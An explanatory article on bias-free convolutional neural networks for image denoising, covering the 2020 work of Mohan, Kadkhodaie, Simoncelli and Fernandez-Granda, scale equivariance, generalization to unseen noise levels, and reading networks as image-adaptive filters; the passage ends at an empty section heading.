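# Eero Simoncelli and colleagues on bias-free image denoising networks

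## The denoising problem and the trouble with additive constants

Image denoising is the task of estimating a clean picture from a copy corrupted by random noise. Since the 2010s the leading tool for it has been the convolutional neural network, a chain of simple filtering steps whose numbers a computer tunes on example images. These networks normally contain additive constants, learned numbers that a layer adds to its result whatever the input. In 2020 Sreyas Mohan, Zahra Kadkhodaie, Eero Simoncelli and Carlos Fernandez-Granda showed in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* that networks with all additive constants removed kept working at noise levels absent from their training, where the ordinary versions failed badly. Removing the constants also makes a network exactly linear around each input, so a researcher can read its action on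 a given picture as a filter adapted to that picture.

All four authors worked at New York University, where Mohan and Kadkhodaie, the joint first authors, were doctoral students. Simoncelli is a vision scientist who builds mathematical models of how brains and machines represent images, and he has used noise removal as one of his test problems since the 1990s. According to his curriculum vitae, *Eero P. Simoncelli*, he joined the university in 1996 and has directed the Center for Computational Neuroscience at the Flatiron Institute since 2020. The National Academy of Sciences has since elected him a member, according to the Simons Foundation's *CCN Director Eero Simoncelli Elected to National Academy of Sciences* (2026).

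### What a denoiser has to do

Write $x$ for the clean image, a list of $N$ pixel values between 0 (black) and 255 (white). The observed image is

$$y = x + n,$$

where $n$ holds one random number per pixel, drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation of those numbers, $\sigma$, is the noise level. At $\sigma = 10$ the grain is faint, and at $\sigma = 100$ it buries most of the detail. A denoiser is a function $f$ that takes $y$ and returns a guess at $x$.

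The usual measure of a guess is its squared error $\|x - f(y)\|^2$, averaged over many images and many draws of noise. The function that minimizes it returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced $y$, each weighted by its probability given $y$. So every good denoiser relies on some model of which images are probable, even if nobody has written that model down. This is much of the reason vision researchers care about denoising. *Denoising* (Milanfar and Delbracio, 2024) describes how the task has also become a building block for other imaging and machine-learning problems, across a literature of tens of thousands of papers.

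Researchers usually report accuracy as peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the squared error per pixel. Higher is better, and halving the MSE adds about 3 decibels. A noisy image that nobody has touched has an MSE of $\sigma^2$, which puts it at about 28 decibels for $\sigma = 10$ and 8 for $\sigma = 100$.

In practice $\sigma$ is often unknown, so a blind denoiser must be trained on a range of noise levels. Researchers choose that range when they make the training data. Pairs of noisy and clean photographs of the same scene are scarce, as Mohan (2022) explained in *Robust and Interpretable Denoising via Deep Learning*, so researchers add synthetic noise to clean photographs. The standard approach was to simulate every noise level that the network might later face. Mohan and colleagues asked what happens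 when the network faces a noise level outside the simulated range.

### Two older methods

Their analysis of networks leans on two classical denoisers. The older is the Wiener filter, which is optimal if images follow a Gaussian distribution whose statistics are the same everywhere in the frame. Simoncelli (2008), in *Capturing Visual Image Properties with Probabilistic Models*, traced this image model to television engineers of the 1950s. Nearby pixels tend to have similar values, so most of the energy in a photograph lies in slow variations across the frame, at low spatial frequencies. At frequency $\omega$ the power is roughly $P(\omega) = A/\omega^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ close to 2. The noise, by contrast, has the same power $\sigma^2$ at every frequency. The Wiener filter splits the noisy image into its frequencies and multiplies each one by

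$$\frac{P(\omega)}{P(\omega) + \sigma^2}.$$

The factor is near 1 where the picture outweighs the noise and near 0 where the noise outweighs the picture. The two are equal where $P(\omega) = \sigma^2$, which for $\gamma = 2$ is at the frequency $\sqrt{A}/\sigma$. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Doubling the noise level halves the crossover frequency and makes the neighbourhood twice as wide, which cancels more noise. But the filter averages the same way everywhere, across edges as well as within smooth areas, so the result looks blurred. The filter also requires the noise level $\sigma$ as an input.

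Wavelet thresholding does better because it uses a better description of photographs. A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a weighted sum of small localized patterns of various sizes and orientations. The weights are called coefficients. Because photographs consist largely of smooth regions interrupted by edges, lines and corners, most coefficients are close to zero and a few are large. If the transform is orthogonal (in effect, a rotation of the space of images), the noise adds an error of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coefficient. A small noisy coefficient is therefore probably noise, and a large one probably comes from the picture.

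Hard thresholding sets every coefficient below some threshold $t$ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Soft thresholding also moves the remaining coefficients toward zero by $t$. Noisier images need a higher threshold, which keeps fewer patterns. Hard thresholding projects the noisy image onto a subspace, the set of all images that the remaining patterns can build. This subspace differs from image to image, and the projection removes the noise outside it. Simoncelli helped develop this family of methods, beginning with a 1996 paper with Edward Adelson. A 2003 paper with Javier Portilla and others, which modelled clusters of neighbouring coefficients jointly, later won a best-paper award from the IEEE Signal Processing Society.

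### Inside the network

A convolutional network has no explicit image model. Each layer slides small filters over its input, computing a weighted sum of the values in a small window, with the same weights at every position. The layer then adds a constant and applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $R(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many networks also use batch normalization, which steadies training by rescaling the numbers in each layer and shifting them by another additive constant.

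Engineers call these constants "biases", which is confusing because the same literature uses the word in two other senses. *Inductive bias* is the preference for some solutions over others that architecture and training impose on a network. Kadkhodaie (2024), in *Natural Image Densities*, removes "network biases" in one chapter and studies "inductive biases" in the next. *Statistical bias* is the gap between an estimator's average output and the truth, and it can exist without additive constants. For example, the Wiener filter only multiplies when applied to images with mean zero, but it shrinks every frequency, so its output averaged over many draws of noise is a blurred version of $x$. A "bias-free" network likewise has no additive constants, but it still has an inductive bias and, in general, a statistical one.

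What the constants do to the output takes only a few lines of algebra. Take a network with two layers, weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and constants $b_1$ and $b_2$:

$$f(y) = W_2\, R(W_1 y + b_1) + b_2.$$

For a particular input $y$, each entry of $W_1 y + b_1$ is either positive, in which case the ReLU lets it through, or not, in which case it becomes zero. Record these outcomes in a diagonal matrix $D_y$ of ones and zeros. For this input, applying the ReLUs is exactly the same as multiplying by $D_y$, so

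$$f(y) = W_2 D_y (W_1 y + b_1) + b_2 = \underbrace{W_2 D_y W_1}_{A_y}\, y + \underbrace{W_2 D_y b_1 + b_2}_{b_y}.$$

With more layers the same substitution goes through once per layer, and the result always has the form

$$f(y) = A_y\, y + b_y.$$

A small change in $y$ that switches no ReLU on or off leaves $A_y$ and $b_y$ unchanged. Within a region of image space where the same ReLUs stay on, the network is therefore affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant. $A_y$ and $b_y$ change from one region to the next, so the function as a whole is piecewise affine. The matrix $A_y$ is the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in output pixel $i$ per unit change in input pixel $j$. The vector $b_y$ is the net bias, the combined effect of all the additive constants on the output for this input. This description is exact for ReLUs, but with smoother nonlinearities the Jacobian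 would give only a first-order estimate of what the network does.

The net bias can change from input to input even though the stored constants are fixed after training. This is because the constants reach the output through the later layers, and the input determines which ReLUs in those layers are active.

Soft thresholding makes a handy miniature, because two ReLUs are enough to build it. For a single coefficient $d$, it is

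$$f(d) = R(d - t) - R(-d - t).$$

With $t = 30$, an input of 140 gives 110, with a slope of 1 and a net bias of $-30$. An input of 12 gives 0, with slope and net bias both zero. The threshold is set entirely by the additive constants, and it suits one noise level. At $\sigma = 10$, fewer than 3 in 1,000 coefficients of pure noise exceed 30 in size. At $\sigma = 90$, about three quarters do, and the fixed threshold subtracts only 30 from each. A deep network has far more freedom and could in principle adjust to the noise it receives, but this small example shows one way constants can tie a denoiser to the noise it was built for.

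### What happens outside the training range

To see what a real network does, Mohan and colleagues looked at the residual, the part of the noisy image that the network removes:

$$y - f(y) = (I - A_y)\,y - b_y,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The residual is the network's estimate of the noise, so for a perfect denoiser it would equal $n$. The formula splits it into a linear term, $(I - A_y)y$, and the net bias. Its size alone is already informative. The error in the denoised image is $n$ minus the residual, so if the residual is much smaller than the noise, the error must be at least as large as the shortfall.

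Their main test case was DnCNN, a denoiser that Kai Zhang and colleagues had published in 2017 and that had become a standard point of comparison. It has 20 convolutional layers, most of them with 64 channels of 3-by-3 filters. The team shrank, flipped and rotated 400 photographs from the Berkeley Segmentation Dataset to produce 541,600 small training patches, and drew a noise level for each patch at random from a fixed range. They trained separate copies on different ranges, then measured the residual and the net bias on 100 patches of 20 by 20 pixels, at noise levels inside and outside the training range.

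In the copy trained on $\sigma$ from 0 to 100, the net bias stayed small and grew only gradually with the noise, which means that the linear term did most of the denoising. The copy trained on 0 to 55 behaved similarly up to 55. Above that, its net bias grew "explosively", in the authors' word, and the residual fell well below the size of the true noise, so the network was leaving a good deal of noise in the image. Mohan also reported the same problem above 30 in a copy trained on 0 to 30.

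The net bias becomes inflated when the noise exceeds the range a network was trained on, not simply when the noise is strong. At $\sigma = 80$, it is unremarkable in the copy trained up to 100 but inflated in the copies trained up to 55 or 30. The problem is not specific to DnCNN. Mohan found similar curves for three networks with quite different architectures: a recurrent network, which feeds its output back in for another pass; a UNet, which works at several image scales; and a simplified DenseNet, which has many shortcut connections between layers.

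These curves show that the failure is associated with the additive constants, but not that the constants cause it. Mohan's thesis describes the overfitting as "associated with wild fluctuations of the net bias" in one place and as "due to the presence of a net bias" in another.

One reason is that $A_y$ and $b_y$ both depend on the same weights and the same pattern of open and closed ReLUs. Unfamiliar noise can push the ReLUs into patterns that did not occur in training, where nothing has constrained either quantity. The growth in the net bias might be a symptom of that, with the real damage in $A_y$. The residual is the linear term minus the net bias, so wherever the net bias is much larger than the residual, the linear term must be almost as large as the net bias and cancel most of it. A plot of their sizes therefore cannot show which one is at fault.

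To isolate the effect of the additive constants, we can train the same architecture without them, from scratch, on the same narrow range of noise, and see whether it still breaks down above that range. Changing the training range doesn't isolate their effect, because it changes every weight in the network too. Subtracting $b_y$ from the output of a trained network would prove little, because training tuned the remaining weights to work with it.

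## How removing the constants extends denoising to unseen noise levels

To run that test, Mohan and colleagues deleted the constants from the convolutional layers. Batch normalization took more care, because it subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. The team removed the subtraction and the offset, which are additive, and kept the division and the learned scale.

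### Scale equivariance

A unit that computes $\max(0, y - 5)$ turns an input of 10 into 5 and an input of 20 into 15, so doubling the input triples the output. Without the constant, the unit computes $\max(0, y)$, which leaves 10 and 20 unchanged, so the output doubles when the input does.

A whole network without constants behaves the same way. For any input $y$ and any number $\alpha \geq 0$,

$$f(\alpha y) = \alpha f(y).$$

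The proof needs two facts. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so $R(\alpha z) = \alpha R(z)$ for the ReLU. Weight matrices are linear, so $W(\alpha z) = \alpha W z$. The factor $\alpha$ therefore passes through one layer after another and comes out at the front:

$$f(\alpha y) = W_L R(\cdots R(W_1 \alpha y)) = \alpha\, W_L R(\cdots R(W_1 y)) = \alpha f(y).$$

Shortcut connections that add or stack the outputs of earlier layers are also linear, so they preserve the network's scale equivariance.

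For a network $f_b$ that keeps its constants $b$, the same steps give only $f_b(\alpha y) = \alpha f_{b/\alpha}(y)$. Making the input nine times larger therefore has the same effect as dividing every constant by nine and then multiplying the output by nine. This is why the soft threshold of 30, which suited faint noise, was far too low once the noise was nine times stronger.

Deleting constants does not guarantee scale equivariance in every architecture. Layer normalization, common in newer networks, divides its input by the input's standard deviation, so scaling the input up or down does not change the output. In *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, Markou (2026) found that adding a single layer normalization to an otherwise exactly scale-equivariant network raised the mismatch between $f(\alpha y)$ and $\alpha f(y)$ from rounding error to about 90% of the size of the output.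 Batch normalization causes a similar problem during training, when it divides by the spread of the current batch, so the lemma holds only after training, when those divisors are fixed.

### Turning strong noise into familiar noise

Write the noise as $\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has standard deviation 1. Suppose a bias-free network has trained on noise levels up to 10 and now receives an image with $\sigma = 90$. Setting $\alpha = 9$ in the lemma gives

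$$f(x + 90\varepsilon) = 9\, f\!\left(\tfrac{x}{9} + 10\varepsilon\right).$$

On the right-hand side, the noise level is 10, a level used in training, and the image is $x$ with its contrast cut to a ninth. Removing strong noise at an unseen level therefore reduces to removing noise at a trained level from a low-contrast image. This identity follows from the lemma. The 2020 paper argues more loosely that "a rescaled image is still an image", so a denoiser should treat the two alike.

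Rescaling shrinks the picture and the noise together, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same and the task gets no easier. Scale equivariance doesn't guarantee good denoising, since the function $f(y) = y$ is scale equivariant and removes no noise. To do well at $\sigma = 90$, the network must also have learned to clean very faint pictures at $\sigma = 10$. Photographs do contain faint patches, such as sky or plaster, which may vary by only a few grey levels. But only an experiment can show whether training on such patches carries over to a faint copy of a face.

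The lemma also implies a limit to generalization. As $\sigma$ grows, $x/\sigma$ approaches zero, so $f(x + \sigma\varepsilon) = \sigma f(x/\sigma + \varepsilon)$ is approximately $\sigma f(\varepsilon)$. Unless the network maps pure noise to exactly zero, its error must eventually grow in proportion to the noise. An ideal denoiser would output the average image at very high noise levels, so its error would level off.

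Mohan and colleagues wrote that their observations "do not fully elucidate how our network achieves its remarkable generalization". They concluded only that the constants prevent generalization and that removing them allows it.

### Four architectures, with and without constants

The evidence for that conclusion is a paired comparison of four architectures (DnCNN, the recurrent network, the UNet and the simplified DenseNet), each trained with and without constants on several ranges of noise. The team trained every network on the 400 Berkeley photographs and tested it on a separate set of 68, at noise levels inside and outside its training range. They reported PSNR and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of light and dark and tracks perceived quality more closely than PSNR does.

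All four architectures showed the same pattern on both measures. The ordinary and bias-free networks did about equally well inside the training range, but outside it the ordinary networks deteriorated sharply while the bias-free ones kept denoising well. In the most extreme example, both versions of DnCNN were trained only on $\sigma$ from 0 to 10 and then tested on a photograph at $\sigma = 90$. The ordinary version did badly, and the bias-free version matched the best methods of the time.

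The two networks in each pair differ only in their constants, so comparing them shows that the constants cause the failure in these architectures. The net-bias curves could not show this. The comparison does not establish whether an ordinary network fails because of its net bias or its Jacobian, since removing the constants changes how both develop during training.

In a smaller experiment, the team trained the networks on Gaussian noise and tested them on uniform noise, whose values are equally likely anywhere within a fixed interval. The bias-free networks again worked at noise levels outside their training range, while the ordinary ones did not. So the benefit does not depend on the exact shape of the noise distribution.

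In the other experiment, the team trained both versions of DnCNN to remove noise ($\sigma$ from 0 to 55) and Gaussian blur (widths from 0 to 4) at once. For any fixed amount of blur, the bias-free network generalized to new noise levels, but it did not generalize to new amounts of blur, where it had no advantage over the ordinary network. This fits the rescaling argument. Multiplying an image by nine makes its noise nine times stronger but doesn't change the width of its blur, so scale equivariance can't turn an unfamiliar blur into a familiar one.

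### Scale equivariance with the constants left in

If scale equivariance is what matters, a network should be able to keep its constants as long as something else enforces the property. Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, provided this test, although they were after a more practical goal. They put a simple wrapper around an existing denoiser $g$. The wrapper computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the noisy image's pixels, subtracts the one and divides by the other, runs $g$ on the result, and then undoes both steps:

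$$f(y) = s\; g\!\left(\frac{y - \mu\mathbf{1}}{s}\right) + \mu\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is an image with every pixel equal to 1. Multiply $y$ by a positive number $a$ and add $b$ to every pixel, and the input to $g$ doesn't change at all. It follows that

$$f(ay + b\mathbf{1}) = a f(y) + b\mathbf{1}.$$

This is normalization equivariance, which covers shifts in brightness as well as changes of scale. Herbreteau and colleagues had introduced it for denoising networks in 2023 by constraining every layer. The wrapper doesn't constrain the layers, so it also works on transformers, whose attention and normalization steps don't fit those constraints. Saied and Fleuret proved that every normalization-equivariant function can be written in the wrapped form.

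Saied and Fleuret trained each network at a single noise level (10, 25 or 50) and tested it over a wide range. Plain DnCNN and plain SwinIR, a transformer, did well only near their training level. With the wrapper, both stayed stable well away from it, and SwinIR trained at 10 could handle an image at 90. The wrapped networks still had all their constants, which qualifies the 2020 conclusion. Additive constants do harm when they tie the whole denoiser to an absolute scale, and deleting them is one of at least two ways to prevent that. Training an unwrapped SwinIR on randomly rescaled and brightened images improved on the plain version, but the network remained less stable than the wrapped one.

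Saied and Fleuret also offered a partial answer to the question about sky and faces. After normalization, a patch's difficulty depends almost entirely on its contrast relative to the noise. A patch whose pixels have standard deviation 20 is about as hard to denoise at $\sigma = 50$ as one with standard deviation 4 at $\sigma = 10$, and photographs contain many of both. They measured difficulty as the distance between the normalized noisy patch and the clean patch after the same shift and scaling. The wrapped network's error depended mainly on this distance and very little on $\sigma$ itself.

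They then checked how much the difficulties overlap. The range containing the middle 95% of difficulties at $\sigma = 10$ includes 88% of the patches at $\sigma = 50$, but the same range at $\sigma = 50$ includes only 19% of the patches at $\sigma = 10$. This would explain why their networks extrapolated more easily to higher noise levels than to lower ones. The wrapper also beat a network that was only scale-equivariant at lower noise levels, while the two were comparable at higher ones.

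The explanation assumes that a patch's structure depends little on its contrast, so that a faint patch looks roughly like a busy one with the contrast turned down. This is plausible for differences in exposure and lighting, but less so for the difference between sky and foliage. Simoncelli and colleagues present it as a modeling assumption.

At the noise level used in training, equivariance sometimes slightly reduces accuracy. On one base architecture at $\sigma = 10$, the unconstrained network scored 34.82 decibels on a standard test set, the wrapped one 34.62 and the scale-equivariant one 34.41. At $\sigma = 50$, all three were within 0.1 decibels of each other. On color images, a transformer called Restormer scored slightly higher with the wrapper than without it at all three noise levels.

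### Uneven noise and a modern bias-free network

Real cameras produce noise that varies across the frame. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Towards Robust Image Denoising with Scale Equivariance*, trained denoisers on uniform Gaussian noise with $\sigma$ between 5 and 20 and tested them on several kinds of noise whose strength varies from pixel to pixel. They compared a plain U-shaped network of convolutions and ReLUs with eight more elaborate designs on photographs of buildings. On ordinary Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 20$, the plain network scored 32.85 decibels, slightly below the best of the others at 32.99. On a mixture of two kinds of noise that the networks were not trained on, it scored highest, at 21.67, while the others ranged from 16.57 to 21.19.

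Zhang and Guo's theoretical argument for this result moves from a single scale factor to a different factor at every pixel, which scale equivariance does not justify. Averaging two neighbouring pixels is scale-equivariant, for example, but doubling only one of them does not double the average. The support for uneven noise is therefore experimental. The eight rivals differ from the plain network in many ways besides scale equivariance, so changes to a single design provide better evidence. In Zhang and Guo's network with ReLUs, replacing their scale-equivariant normalization with layer normalization cut the score on mixed noise from 24.17 to 21.88 decibels. But replacing the ReLUs with a smooth activation function that breaks scale equivariance, while keeping their normalization, still gave 24.13, so exact equivariance may not be necessary if the network comes close enough.

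Markou applied the bias-free approach to a more modern architecture in BF-ConvUNext (July 2026), a small blind denoiser for color images with about 820,000 parameters and no additive constants. Markou trained it on noise levels up to about 64. On 100 test patches, it scored 28.9 decibels at $\sigma = 65$, 22.8 at 150 and 20.0 at 200, with no sudden collapse.

These scores show that a modern bias-free network can degrade gracefully, but they don't show that the missing constants are the reason. Markou didn't train a control network that keeps its constants, and says that this would be the clean comparison. Markou also clips every noisy pixel to the range from black to white before the network receives it, which removes the most extreme errors. With unclipped noise at $\sigma = 200$, the noisy image would score about 2.1 decibels before denoising. The clipped input scores 7.4, which corresponds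 to a typical error of roughly 110 grey levels, so the test is much milder than the nominal noise level implies. Clipping also breaks the rescaling identity, because clipping an image and then scaling down its pixel values gives a different result from scaling them down first.

### How one image reveals its noise level

A blind denoiser has to estimate from the image itself how strongly to smooth. For a simplified example, suppose that clean images varied along only $k$ of the $N$ independent directions in image space. The other $N - k$ directions would contain only noise, and the average squared value along them would estimate $\sigma^2$. An image of 80 by 80 pixels has $N = 6{,}400$. If $k$ were 100, the estimate would typically be off by $\sqrt{2/6300}$, or less than 2%. If $k$ were equal to $N$, no direction would contain only noise, and the denoiser could mistake fine texture for noise.

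Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026), in *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, proved a much more general version. Simoncelli is one of the four authors. Their clean images need not lie in a flat subspace. They define the intrinsic dimension $k$ through the number of tiny balls needed to cover the set of clean images: $k$ is one plus the logarithm of that number. Given one noisy image, they consider how probable each noise level is, and show that the probability concentrates around the true one. In terms of $1/\sigma^2$, the relative squared error is at most of the order of

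$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{k^2}{N^2},$$

which is tiny when the data have few intrinsic dimensions relative to pixels. A simulation with $k = 2$ agreed. The estimates were widely scattered when the data had only two coordinates in total, and clustered tightly when they had many more.

In *A Statistical Theory for Blind Denoising*, Shen (2026) showed that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors across all such sets of images, even if it uses the exact distribution of clean images. Having many pixels isn't enough for an accurate estimate, since variation in the picture can look like a change in the noise. A low intrinsic dimension is sufficient but not necessary. Shen found that some distributions that spread over all $N$ dimensions also allow accurate estimates, provided they are tightly concentrated around a single peak.

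To see whether trained networks use this, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of U-Nets on photographs of faces and of bedrooms. The networks in each pair were as similar as possible, except that one received the noise level as an extra input and the other, the blind network, did not. The two had equal PSNR, so having to work out the noise level from the image did not measurably hurt the blind network's performance.

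This result concerns noise within the networks' training range, which extended to $\sigma = 3$ on a 0-to-1 intensity scale (765 on the 0-to-255 scale) and left little stronger noise to extrapolate to. The result also isn't evidence for removing the constants, because the paper does not describe the U-Nets as bias-free, and their layer normalization would break scale equivariance even without any constants.

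Inferring the noise level and responding to it properly are separate problems. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also trained a small four-layer network just to estimate $\sigma$, and it stayed accurate beyond its training range. An image with unfamiliar noise therefore still contains the information needed to estimate $\sigma$, yet DnCNN can fail to denoise it. A scale-equivariant denoiser doesn't need the absolute value of $\sigma$. Its outputs for $x + 90\varepsilon$ and $x/9 + 10\varepsilon$ differ only by a factor of nine, so it can respond only to the strength of the noise relative to the picture.

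An observation in the paper's appendix complicates the case against constants. Kadkhodaie and colleagues noticed, but give no figures to show, that networks trained to output the clean image generalized to some extent beyond their training noise, while networks trained to output the residual did not. They suggest this is because it is easier for a network to represent a constant, such as the average image, than to copy its input. At extreme noise levels the average image is close to the best available answer, but a scale-equivariant network cannot converge to it because the network's output has to grow with its input.

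## Reading the network as a filter that adapts to each image

Deleting the constants also simplifies the formula for a network's output. The net bias $b_y$ is then zero for every input, so $f(y) = A_y y + b_y$ becomes

$$f(y) = A_y\, y.$$

This is exact, with no approximation error. For a single output pixel $i$ it reads

$$f(y)_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} A_y(i,j)\, y_j,$$

so each denoised pixel is a weighted sum of noisy pixels, and row $i$ of the Jacobian holds the weights. Mohan and colleagues call these rows adaptive filters.

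In an ordinary network, the weighted sum differs from the output by $b_y$. This difference can be noticeable even without unfamiliar noise. Reehorst and Schniter (2018), in *Regularization by Denoising*, measured it for a standard DnCNN on small image patches, and their result corresponds to about 13% of the size of the output.

The subscript in $A_y$ matters, because the weights change with the image. Take a picture of two pixels and a bias-free unit that estimates the first:

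$$f_1(y) = \frac{y_1 + y_2}{2} + \frac{\max(0,\; y_1 - 3y_2)}{2}.$$

For the input $(10, 8)$, the ReLU is off, so the weights are $(1/2, 1/2)$ and the output is 9, the average. For $(10, 2)$, the first pixel is more than three times as bright as the second, so the ReLU turns on. The weights become $(1, -1)$ and the output is 8. These two pixels lie on opposite sides of an edge, and the unit no longer averages them.

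Each output is a weighted sum, but the function as a whole is not linear. A linear function would map the sum of the two inputs, $(20, 10)$, to $9 + 8 = 17$, while this one gives 15. However, multiplying the input by a positive number doesn't turn any ReLU on or off, so a bias-free network applies the same filters to a picture and to a low-contrast copy of it.

### What the filters look like

Mohan and colleagues plotted the filters for a few pixels in example photographs at several noise levels, for all four of their architectures. As the noise grew, the filters spread over a wider area, as a Wiener filter does. Unlike a Wiener filter, they also depended on the local image content, so they could differ considerably between pixels in the same photograph. In smooth regions they averaged broadly, and near a boundary they put little weight on pixels across it.

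The weights in each filter summed to about one, so each output was a kind of local average. The toy unit's weights at $(10, 2)$ sum to zero instead, so brightening both pixels by 1 leaves its output at 8, when the estimate should rise to 9. A bias-free architecture does not force the weights to sum to one. The 2020 networks learned to do this from photographs, whereas the wrapper that Saied and Fleuret built enforces it. Some of the learned weights were negative, so a brighter noisy pixel at those positions lowers the estimate.

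These plots are examples, not statistics over many pixels. Experiments on video tested the filter interpretation harder. Mohan, Dev Sheth and others trained a bias-free network to estimate each frame from five consecutive noisy frames, then computed its filters across space and time. The filters moved with objects from frame to frame, closely enough to yield accurate estimates of optical flow, the displacement of each pixel between frames, although the network had received no information about motion in training.

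### The signal subspace

A filter describes one output pixel. To describe the whole matrix at once, Mohan and colleagues used the singular value decomposition, which writes the Jacobian as $A_y = U S V^{\mathsf T}$. The columns $U_i$ and $V_i$ are patterns, images of the same size as the input, and the patterns within each set are perpendicular and have length one. The diagonal matrix $S$ holds the singular values $s_i$, which are never negative. The output becomes

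$$f(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \,(V_i^{\mathsf T} y)\, U_i.$$

For each $i$, the product $V_i^{\mathsf T} y$ measures how much of the pattern $V_i$ the noisy image contains. The network multiplies that amount by the singular value $s_i$, scales $U_i$ by the result, and adds it to the output. If $s_i$ is near 0, the network almost removes the pattern. If $s_i$ is 1 and $U_i$ equals $V_i$, the pattern passes through unchanged.

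The team computed this decomposition for a bias-free DnCNN on ten photographs of 40 by 40 pixels at $\sigma = 50$. Each Jacobian has 1,600 singular values, and most of them were close to zero. For the rest, $U_i$ and $V_i$ were nearly identical. The network therefore approximately projected the noisy image onto a small signal subspace, much as wavelet thresholding does. When plotted as images, the patterns the network kept showed features of the clean photograph, and the ones it suppressed looked like unstructured noise.

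Singular values fall anywhere between "kept" and "removed", so the size of the subspace needs a definition. The team used the effective dimensionality

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2.$$

If every singular value were 0 or 1, $d$ would simply count the ones. It also measures how much noise gets through. Pure noise $n$ has variance $\sigma^2$ along each of the perpendicular patterns $V_i$, and the network multiplies that variance by $s_i^2$. For a fixed $A_y$, the average squared size of the surviving noise is therefore

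$$\mathbb{E}\,\|A_y n\|^2 = \sigma^2 \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2 = \sigma^2 d.$$

As the noise level rose, $d$ fell roughly as $1/\sigma$, averaged over the ten photographs. The smaller subspaces also lay almost entirely inside the larger ones. In ten images, the subspace for $\sigma = 10$ contained more than 95% of the squared length of the axes found at higher noise levels. If that subspace had 250 of the 1,600 dimensions, it would contain only about 16% of the squared length of a random direction. As noise increases, the network thus drops patterns from its set and adds few new ones.

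The signal subspace also has to contain the clean image, or the projection would damage it. Across 50 images and noise levels from 10 to 100, projecting the clean image onto the first $d$ patterns preserved nearly all of its squared norm, the sum of its squared pixel values. This test is lenient because average brightness dominates that sum. In a photograph with a mean pixel value of 120 and a standard deviation of 50, the mean accounts for 85% of the sum, so a subspace could lose a fair amount of texture and still preserve nearly all of the squared norm.

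### How the error grows with the noise

The shrinking subspace explains how accuracy changes with the noise level. If we treat $A_y$ as fixed while the noise varies, the total squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|A_y(x+n) - x\|^2 = \underbrace{\|A_y x - x\|^2}_{\text{signal error}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2 d}_{\text{noise error}}.$$

The signal error is damage to the picture itself. Mohan and colleagues dropped it, on the grounds that the clean image lies almost entirely in the signal subspace. Writing the observed trend as $d \approx \alpha/\sigma$, where $\alpha$ is now a constant of proportionality, they obtained

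$$\text{MSE} \approx \sigma^2 d \approx \alpha\sigma,$$

with MSE here meaning the total over all pixels.

Suppose $d$ is 100 at $\sigma = 25$ and 50 at $\sigma = 50$. Doubling the noise then doubles the error, from $625 \times 100 = 62{,}500$ to $2{,}500 \times 50 = 125{,}000$. If the denoiser always projected onto the same 100 dimensions, the error would quadruple to 250,000. When $d$ halves in this way, doubling $\sigma$ lowers the PSNR of the noisy image by 6 dB but that of the denoised image by only 3 dB. The measured curves of output PSNR against input PSNR also have a slope of about one half, even for networks trained only on noise levels up to 10.

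The argument for dropping the signal error is weaker than it looks. A 40-by-40 photograph with the mean and standard deviation above has a squared norm of about 27 million. Losing 1% of that would add 270,000 to the error, more than twice the example's noise error at $\sigma = 50$.

The proportionality can survive even if the signal error is large. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, analysed an idealized denoiser that works in a fixed set of patterns and sets its shrinkage factors from the clean image. A special case of their result fits the 2020 measurements. Sort the picture's squared coefficients from largest to smallest and suppose that the $k$-th is $C/k^2$. The number $M$ that exceed the noise variance satisfies $C/M^2 = \sigma^2$, so $M = \sqrt{C}/\sigma$, which is the observed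 trend in $d$. Keeping those $M$ coefficients and discarding the rest gives

$$\underbrace{M\sigma^2}_{\text{noise error}} = \sqrt{C}\,\sigma, \qquad \underbrace{\sum_{k>M} \frac{C}{k^2}}_{\text{signal error}} \approx \frac{C}{M} = \sqrt{C}\,\sigma.$$

The signal error is as large as the noise error and also grows in proportion to $\sigma$, so including it doubles the constant without changing the slope. The slope would change if the coefficients decayed at a different rate, so its value of one half depends on the statistics of photographs as well as on the network.

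### One input at a time

Mohan and colleagues concede that their interpretations are "very local", because small changes in the image switch ReLUs on or off and so change the matrix. In the two-pixel unit, lowering one pixel by 0.1, from $(10, 3.4)$ to $(10, 3.3)$, changes the weights from $(1/2, 1/2)$ to $(1, -1)$, while the output stays at 6.7. DnCNN has roughly two million ReLU outputs for a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, so a second draw of noise on the same photograph will switch many of them. Each switch may have little effect, but a filter plotted for one noisy image isn't guaranteed to resemble the filter for the next, even though $f(y) = A_y y$ holds exactly for both.

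The Jacobian also gives the filter without the computation that selected it. At $(10, 2)$, the second pixel has a weight of $-1$ and contributes $-2$ to the sum. It had another role, since the ReLU turned on only because that pixel was so dark, and the weight contains no trace of this. For a deep network without shortcut connections,

$$A_y = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1,$$

where each diagonal matrix $D_k$ records which ReLUs in layer $k$ are on. The weights $W_k$ are the same for every image, so all the adaptation is in the $D_k$. Multiplying everything together shows that the filter stops at an edge. To find out how the network detected the edge, a researcher would have to study the layers separately.

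### Is the Jacobian symmetric?

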